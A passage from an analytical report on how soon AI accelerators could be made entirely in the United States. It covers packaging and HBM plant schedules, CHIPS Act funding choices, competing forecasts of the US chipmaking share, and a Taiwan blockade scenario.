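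It is unclear how much of the Peoria plant's capacity will go to AI accelerators. TrendForce noted that Amkor and TSMC's original 2024 agreement covered both CoWoS and InFO, a thinner kind of package that Apple uses in iPhones. Apple could fill a large part of the first phase with phone chips.

TSMC has brought its own Arizona packaging plant forward. EMSNow's *TSMC Reportedly to Break Ground on U.S. Advanced Packaging Plants in 2028* relayed a report that the company would start building in 2028 and begin with SoIC, a way of stacking logic dies, instead of CoWoS. But construction had started by April 2026, when TSMC's Kevin Zhang told Reuters that the site would have both CoWoS and 3D stacking "before 2029". TSMC has not announced which chips it will package there, as GeekRadar noted in December.

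Intel already runs advanced packaging at scale in New Mexico, mainly for its own processors. Google has reportedly booked Intel to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. For comparison, analysts cut their forecast of Google's entire 2026 output from 4 million chips to 3 million, reportedly because CoWoS capacity was short, according to CNAS. Neither company has confirmed the booking, and some of the TPUs might be packaged at Intel's plants in Malaysia instead of New Mexico.

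All these plants will depend on imported substrates at first. Japan and Taiwan make most of the resin substrates that large AI chips use. Absolics, a subsidiary of the South Korean company SKC, is trying to make an American alternative in Covington, Georgia. Its substrates have a glass core, which stays flatter than resin as packages get larger and can carry finer wiring. Chip designers can't switch from resin to glass without designing and testing a package for it, so Absolics is more likely to supply future accelerators than to replace the imports that Blackwell and Rubin need.

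### The earliest date for an accelerator built in the United States

An accelerator with US-made logic, US packaging and US-stacked memory can't ship until the last of the three steps is available.

| Step | Plant | Expected start of volume production | What would still come from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 nm logic | TSMC, Phoenix | Running since late 2024 | – |
| 3 nm logic | TSMC, Phoenix | Second half of 2027 | – |
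| Packaging | Amkor, Peoria | Early 2028 | HBM and substrates |
| Packaging | TSMC, Phoenix | Before 2029 | HBM and substrates |
| HBM stacking | SK hynix, West Lafayette | Second half of 2029 | DRAM dies |

SK hynix's Indiana plant will be the last to start production, so it determines when accelerators with US-made memory and packaging could be ready. If mass production starts in the third quarter of 2029, the memory stacks must still pass customers' tests and be packaged in Arizona. A few accelerators might be ready in late 2029, but substantial volume is more likely in 2030. Tom's Hardware had estimated 2028 to 2029, based on SK hynix's old schedule.

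Any further delay in Indiana would push the date back by the same amount. Amkor or TSMC's 3 nm fab could start a year late, and Indiana would still be the last to start. Micron could bring the date forward by opening a US stacking line before the middle of 2029, but it has announced no such schedule. A delay at Amkor would matter more to a buyer who will accept Korean HBM and wants only the logic and packaging done in the United States, which could happen in 2028.

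The first such accelerator may be an older design. Nvidia's 2025 roadmap paired HBM4E with Rubin Ultra, planned for late 2027. If Rubin Ultra is the first Nvidia chip to go through all three steps in the United States, it will be about two years old by then. It would still contain Korean DRAM dies and, most likely, a Japanese or Taiwanese substrate. An accelerator that also has American memory dies depends on Micron's plans for stacking, which have no date.

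### Did CHIPS neglect packaging?

VerWey warned about this gap two months before Congress passed the act. He noted that the legislation allowed Commerce to fund advanced packaging but did not require it to. He wanted packaging to grow alongside the new fabs, so he recommended that Commerce favour fab proposals that included a packaging plant on the same site, and that it support suppliers of materials such as substrates. Hunt, also at CSET, had put leading-edge logic first. The two positions are compatible, since VerWey was not asking Commerce to support fewer fabs.

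Commerce did not follow that advice with TSMC, whose award covers three fabs but no packaging plant. By CSIS's count, contract packaging firms received only 3% of the incentives. CSIS concluded in March 2026 that the United States would rely on Taiwan until at least 2028, and the construction schedules support that conclusion. Even if Amkor's plant opens on time, wafers from Phoenix will have been going to Taiwan for more than three years by then.

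One defence is that packaging plants tend to follow fabs. A packaging plant without nearby fabs would have had to import its logic dies as well as its memory, and few customers would have paid for that in 2022. Later events partly support this argument. TSMC brought its packaging plant forward as its plans for Arizona grew, and Amkor filled its first phase before finishing the building. CHIPS money was also small compared with industry spending. TSMC puts 10–20% of its capital spending into advanced packaging, testing, mask-making and related work, according to Wallstreetcn, or roughly $6–11 billion in 2026. The three CHIPS awards for packaging total $940 million.

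But the defence doesn't explain why Commerce waited for customers to ask. A packaging plant takes years to build, so it will open late if construction starts only after the wafers appear. Commerce might have shortened the gap without a larger grant by making packaging a condition of TSMC's award, but it badly wanted TSMC to build in Arizona and may not have had the leverage to insist.

Supporters of the programme can also point to its research money. The act told NIST to set up a national programme for advanced packaging, as CSIS's *CHIPS+ and Semiconductor Packaging* describes. The US Department of Commerce completed $1.4 billion of awards under it in January 2025. About $1.1 billion was for Natcast, the non-profit organisation that ran the CHIPS research centre, and $300 million was for work on substrates by Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University. Commerce later cancelled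 or paused awards under the programme, which weakens the supporters' argument.

In July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent with seven new companies for up to $874 million of research funding, in return for a minority stake in each, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*. GlobalFoundries would get the most, $300 million, to put optical links next to AI processors. Kepler would get $245 million to develop a new kind of AI memory. The work closest to packaging is at Multibeam, which would get $140 million for new ways to connect stacked chips, and Thintronics, which would get $50 million for insulating materials. The other three companies work on an experimental type of processor, counterfeit chip detection and materials for optical components.

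The letters are not final awards, and Commerce still has to examine each project. They could affect accelerators in the 2030s. None of them would fund a CoWoS line or an HBM stacking plant, so they will not allow Phoenix's wafers to stay in Arizona any sooner.

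## What share of AI chips may be made in the United States

Forecasts of the US share of advanced chipmaking range from about a tenth to a half. Much of the spread is because some forecasters estimated a share of world output, while others estimated a share of TSMC's capacity or of American demand. None of them counted AI chips separately.

### Where the forecasts come from

The best-known figure comes from a February 2024 speech by Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary. She expected the United States to make "roughly 20%" of the world's leading-edge logic chips by 2030, according to the US Department of Commerce transcript. NIST later changed the figure to "at least 20%" and added a projection for memory. The White House's *Two Years after the CHIPS and Science Act* (August 2024) gave a higher share and a later date.

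Two lower forecasts came from outside the US government. The Economist's *Why Trump's MAGA AI ambitions will be still tied to Taiwan* reported one by the research group Bloomberg Intelligence. IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026) reported the other, by Lien Hsien-ming, president of Taiwan's Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* reported TSMC's own figure, which C. C. Wei gave on an earnings call in April 2025. The most optimistic analyst forecast came from the broker Bernstein. Zuhair's *President Trump's "Made in USA" Narrative Might Have Failed For the iPhone* relayed it from Nikkei Asia.

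| Who | When | Share | Of what | By when | TSMC's Arizona plan at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS office | February 2024 | About 20%, later "at least 20%" | World output of leading-edge logic | 2030 | $40 billion |
| CHIPS office | 2024 | About 10% | World output of leading-edge memory | 2035 | – |
| White House | August 2024 | Nearly 30% | World supply of leading-edge chips | 2032 | $65 billion |
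| Bloomberg Intelligence | Early 2025 | About 10% | TSMC's leading-edge capacity | 2030 | $65 billion |
| TSMC | April 2025 | About 30% | TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and newer | On completion, no year given | $165 billion |
| Bernstein | 2025 | Up to 50% | US chip demand | 2032 | $165 billion |
| Chung-Hua Institution | January 2026 | Under 15% | TSMC's most advanced production | 2029 | $165 billion |
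| Trump administration | January 2026 | 40% | Taiwan's supply chain or US demand; accounts differ | End of Trump's term | $165 billion |
| President Trump | Early July 2026 | 50% | World chip market | No date | $165 billion |

All of these figures predate TSMC's decision in mid-July 2026 to raise the plan to $265 billion.

The administration's 40% goal has been described in two ways. Commerce Secretary Lutnick spoke of drawing 40% of Taiwan's supply chain to the United States, according to IntelliNews. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) describes the goal as meeting 40% of US demand for advanced chips from domestic fabs, which is a much smaller task. Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, so 40% of its capacity would be about 36% of the world's. If Americans buy half of all leading-edge logic, 40% of US demand is 20% of world output, the same as the CHIPS office's projection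 for 2030. Dan Kim, formerly the CHIPS office's chief economist, used the one-half share as an example in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, and added that AI had since pushed US consumption up.

In February 2026, Taiwan's government called shifting 40% of chip capacity to the United States "impossible". This leaves open whether US fabs could meet 40% of US demand, which is a smaller goal. In July, when Trump spoke of a US share of half the world market, Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, replied that US capacity was unlikely to match TSMC's in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). He pointed to plans for 16 fabs in Taiwan, according to *TSMC Taiwan Capacity Unrivaled by US* (2026).

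TSMC's 30% figure excludes the 3 nm and 4 nm nodes that today's accelerators use, so it isn't directly comparable with Bloomberg Intelligence's 10%. In the second quarter of 2026, 2 nm accounted for only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue, compared with 30% for 3 nm. TSMC's figure will matter more as chip designers move to the newer nodes.

Lien's forecast assumes that the third Arizona fab will not be in production in 2029. That now looks less certain, since the equipment schedule Chen reports could allow production in late 2028. The July expansion is unlikely to affect the US share before 2030. The engineering firm Exyte estimates that an American fab takes about 38 months to get ready for production, roughly twice as long as one in Taiwan. At that pace, even the fifth fab, where TSMC broke ground this month, would not be ready until early 2030.

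### Arizona's share of accelerator logic

To get a share for AI chips, one needs to know how many wafers they use. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, works this out from the chip sales of Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, using the size of each die and the share of dies that work. For total supply, it divides TSMC's revenue from its 3 nm and 5 nm families by the price of a wafer, then adds an allowance for other foundries. (Blackwell's 4 nm process belongs to the 5 nm family.)

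By this method, the world made 3.2–3.5 million advanced wafers for the chips of 2025, and the four designers used roughly 380,000–420,000 of them, or about 12%. A newer version of Epoch AI's model estimates a total of about 3.8 million and an AI share of about 10%. That gives nearly the same number of AI wafers, so 400,000 is a reasonable round figure.

That is a small number for an industry so short of chips. The same four companies took around 90% of the world's HBM and nearly as large a share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, but Apple alone probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four combined. One fab of ordinary size could therefore make a large share of the world's accelerator logic if its owner used its wafers for AI chips.

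Arizona's output is less certain. Bloomberg Intelligence expected the United States to have 3.5% of TSMC's leading-edge capacity by the end of 2025, which comes to only about 10,000 a month if its definition matches Epoch's. As an illustration, take the 20,000 a month that TSMC originally planned and suppose that half go to accelerators. That gives 120,000 wafers a year, or about 30% of what the four designers used in 2025. Other assumptions give very different answers:

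| Arizona wafers per month | A quarter go to AI | Half go to AI | All go to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8% | 15% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 15% | 30% | 60% |
| 30,000 | 23% | 45% | 90% |

Half is probably too high. *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) reports that AMD processor dies and Apple phone chips made up most of Arizona's early production, while Nvidia's much larger GPU dies were made in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. Apple still uses much of the fab's capacity. The world total of 400,000 is also too low, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* does not track Meta, Microsoft, Tesla or Chinese designers such as Huawei. The 30% is the share the fab could have made. Nvidia celebrated its first Blackwell wafer from Phoenix only in October 2025, so Arizona's actual share that year was close to zero.

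### Why the share of finished accelerators was zero

The United States did no CoWoS packaging in 2025, so it would have made no finished accelerators even if Arizona fabs had made 30% of the logic. If a buyer requires a step to be done in the United States, the US share of finished chips can't exceed the US share of that step.

The smallest US share of any production step is an upper limit on the share of AI chips made entirely in the United States. If the United States made 30% of the world's logic dies and did 30% of the packaging, but the Arizona packaging plants used only dies from Taiwan, no accelerator would go through both steps in the United States.

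According to Epoch AI's data, the four designers used roughly 560,000 CoWoS wafers, which carry the interposers, for their 400,000 logic wafers in 2025. That is about 1.4 per logic wafer, because an interposer has to hold the memory as well. At that ratio, Arizona would need about 14,000 CoWoS wafers a month to package the dies from 120,000 logic wafers a year. TSMC's entire CoWoS capacity at the end of 2023 was 13,000–16,000 wafers a month.

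### The same sum for 2029

By 2029 Arizona should have more fabs, but AI will also need more wafers. Wafer use grows more slowly than AI computing power, which has more than tripled each year, because each generation of chips gets more computing out of a wafer. Projecting wafer use from the growth in computing power would therefore overstate it. Tripling every year for four years is a factor of 81, which would turn 400,000 wafers into about 32 million, over eight times the world's advanced output in 2025.

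Epoch's estimates of spending on logic suggest that AI's wafer use slightly more than doubled from 2024 to 2025. Reported growth in CoWoS capacity suggests a further rise of nearly 60% in 2026. The middle case below assumes that wafer use in 2029 will be four times the 2025 level, which means average growth of about 41% a year.

TSMC said in 2022 that its first two Arizona fabs would together make more than 600,000 wafers a year, or 50,000 a month. The third fab may also be making wafers by 2029, so the middle case adds 10,000 a month.

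| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona wafers per month | 50,000 | 60,000 | 70,000 |
| Part going to accelerators | One-third | Half | Two-thirds |
| Arizona wafers for accelerators per year | 200,000 | 360,000 | 560,000 |
| World use compared with 2025 | 6 times | 4 times | 3 times |
| World wafers for accelerators per year | 2.4 million | 1.6 million | 1.2 million |
| **Arizona's share of accelerator logic** | **8%** | **23%** | **47%** |

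In the middle case, Arizona makes three times as many wafers as in the 2025 illustration, but its share falls from 30% to 23%. That 23% includes the 4 nm fab, although few new accelerators will use that node by 2029. Without the fab, the share drops to 15%. If Intel and Samsung used 10,000 US wafers a month for accelerators, the US share would rise by 7.5 percentage points.

Limited US packaging capacity will probably keep the US share of finished accelerators well below these figures. In the middle case, the world would need almost 190,000 CoWoS wafers a month, so a US capacity of 10,000 a month would cover about 5% of accelerators, however many logic dies were made in Phoenix. If the memory stacks must also come from a US plant, the share for 2029 is close to zero, because SK hynix's Indiana plant will barely have started production.

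### How much is enough

The case for a large US share starts with the harm that losing access to chips would do. Patel and colleagues cite a White House official's estimate that the 2021 chip shortage, which mostly involved older chips, cost about $240 billion, or 1% of US GDP. They argue that losing advanced logic chips would be far worse and that rebuilding production from nothing would take decades. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, argued on ChinaTalk that a country that prepares only for peace may have to give way early in a crisis because it cannot bear what comes next.

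Kim, on the same programme, thought a large share was the wrong aim for the CHIPS Act. When security officials asked whether the money could free the country from dependence on China and Taiwan, he told them that $39 billion was not enough but $3 trillion might be. The CHIPS office chose not to set production targets. Kim said that targets would have implied self-sufficiency, that building that much capacity at once would have crashed the market, and that the companies weren't willing to do it.

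Kim distinguishes capacity, the volume a country can make, from capability, which is knowing how to make a particular product at any volume. A fab with spare machines is of little use to Nvidia if nobody has qualified Nvidia's chip there, and Kim estimates that qualifying a GPU takes two to three years. He would therefore judge a supply chain by how long it takes to return to normal after a disruption. One qualified US line can shorten that time a great deal even if its share of world output is tiny. The CHIPS office considered paying companies to adapt their designs to a second site. The distinction is useful even though Kim is defending a programme he helped to design.

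Kim would also accept memory from allies, because DRAM is standardised and buyers can switch makers far more easily than they can with logic dies.

The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, goes further and sees value in the dependence itself. Taiwan's chips give the United States a strong interest in the island's security, often called the silicon shield, and Stimson argues that closer cooperation on AI could strengthen it. Another Stimson commentary supports building US fabs to supplement Taiwan's but expects most advanced chips to come from the island for the foreseeable future. It warns that American demands to move 40% of production unsettle the Taiwanese and help pro-Beijing voices there. Stimson accepts that the shield does not make Taiwan invincible. If deterrence fails, US dependence on Taiwan's chips would also make the damage to the United States worse.

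### If Taiwan's exports stopped

If a blockade stopped all exports from Taiwan in January 2027 while South Korea and Japan kept shipping, existing AI data centres would keep running, so the shortage would affect new ones. TSMC's Phoenix plant could keep making Blackwell dies until its supplies ran out. That might not take long, since most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have no plant in Arizona, according to Patel and colleagues. South Korean companies could still supply the HBM3E memory that Blackwell uses. HBM4, the next generation, would be harder to get because SK hynix buys the base dies for it from TSMC.

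The finished dies would then pile up in Phoenix. Intel's New Mexico plant can do advanced packaging, but Nvidia designed Blackwell for CoWoS and would have to redesign and retest the package. Even if that took half as long as Kim's estimate for qualifying a chip in a new fab, the United States would package almost no new Nvidia accelerators for a year or more. Arizona's share of the world's accelerator logic, whether 3% or 30%, would make little difference during that time.

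The outcome would be better by late 2029 if the Arizona packaging plants had opened on time. The government could order the Phoenix fabs to make AI dies instead of phone chips, so there would be plenty of logic wafers. With 10,000 CoWoS wafers a month, the country could package the dies from about 86,000 logic wafers a year, enough for about 2 million GPUs of Blackwell's size. That is about a fifth of the wafers the four designers used in 2025, and less than a quarter of the accelerator wafers Arizona would be making in the middle case. Packaging would limit the output of finished chips, so doubling packaging capacity would double output, and another logic fab would not increase it.

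If the conflict also cut off South Korea, output would fall back to almost nothing once HBM stocks ran out, unless Micron had begun stacking its Idaho dies in the United States by then.

Kim's emphasis on capability holds up well in this scenario, since the first qualified packaging line would increase supply more than any number of extra logic wafers. But capability alone would leave the country with few chips for years, because a new American fab takes more than three years to build. The advocates of a large share are therefore right that a quick recovery requires substantial capacity in place beforehand, though their argument now applies more to packaging and memory than to logic.

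The scenario cannot settle Stimson's argument, which is about making a cut-off less likely. It also covers only one kind of disruption. In 2026 the war in Iran halted helium production in Qatar, which had supplied 34% of the world's helium, and fabs in Arizona need helium just as those in Taiwan do.
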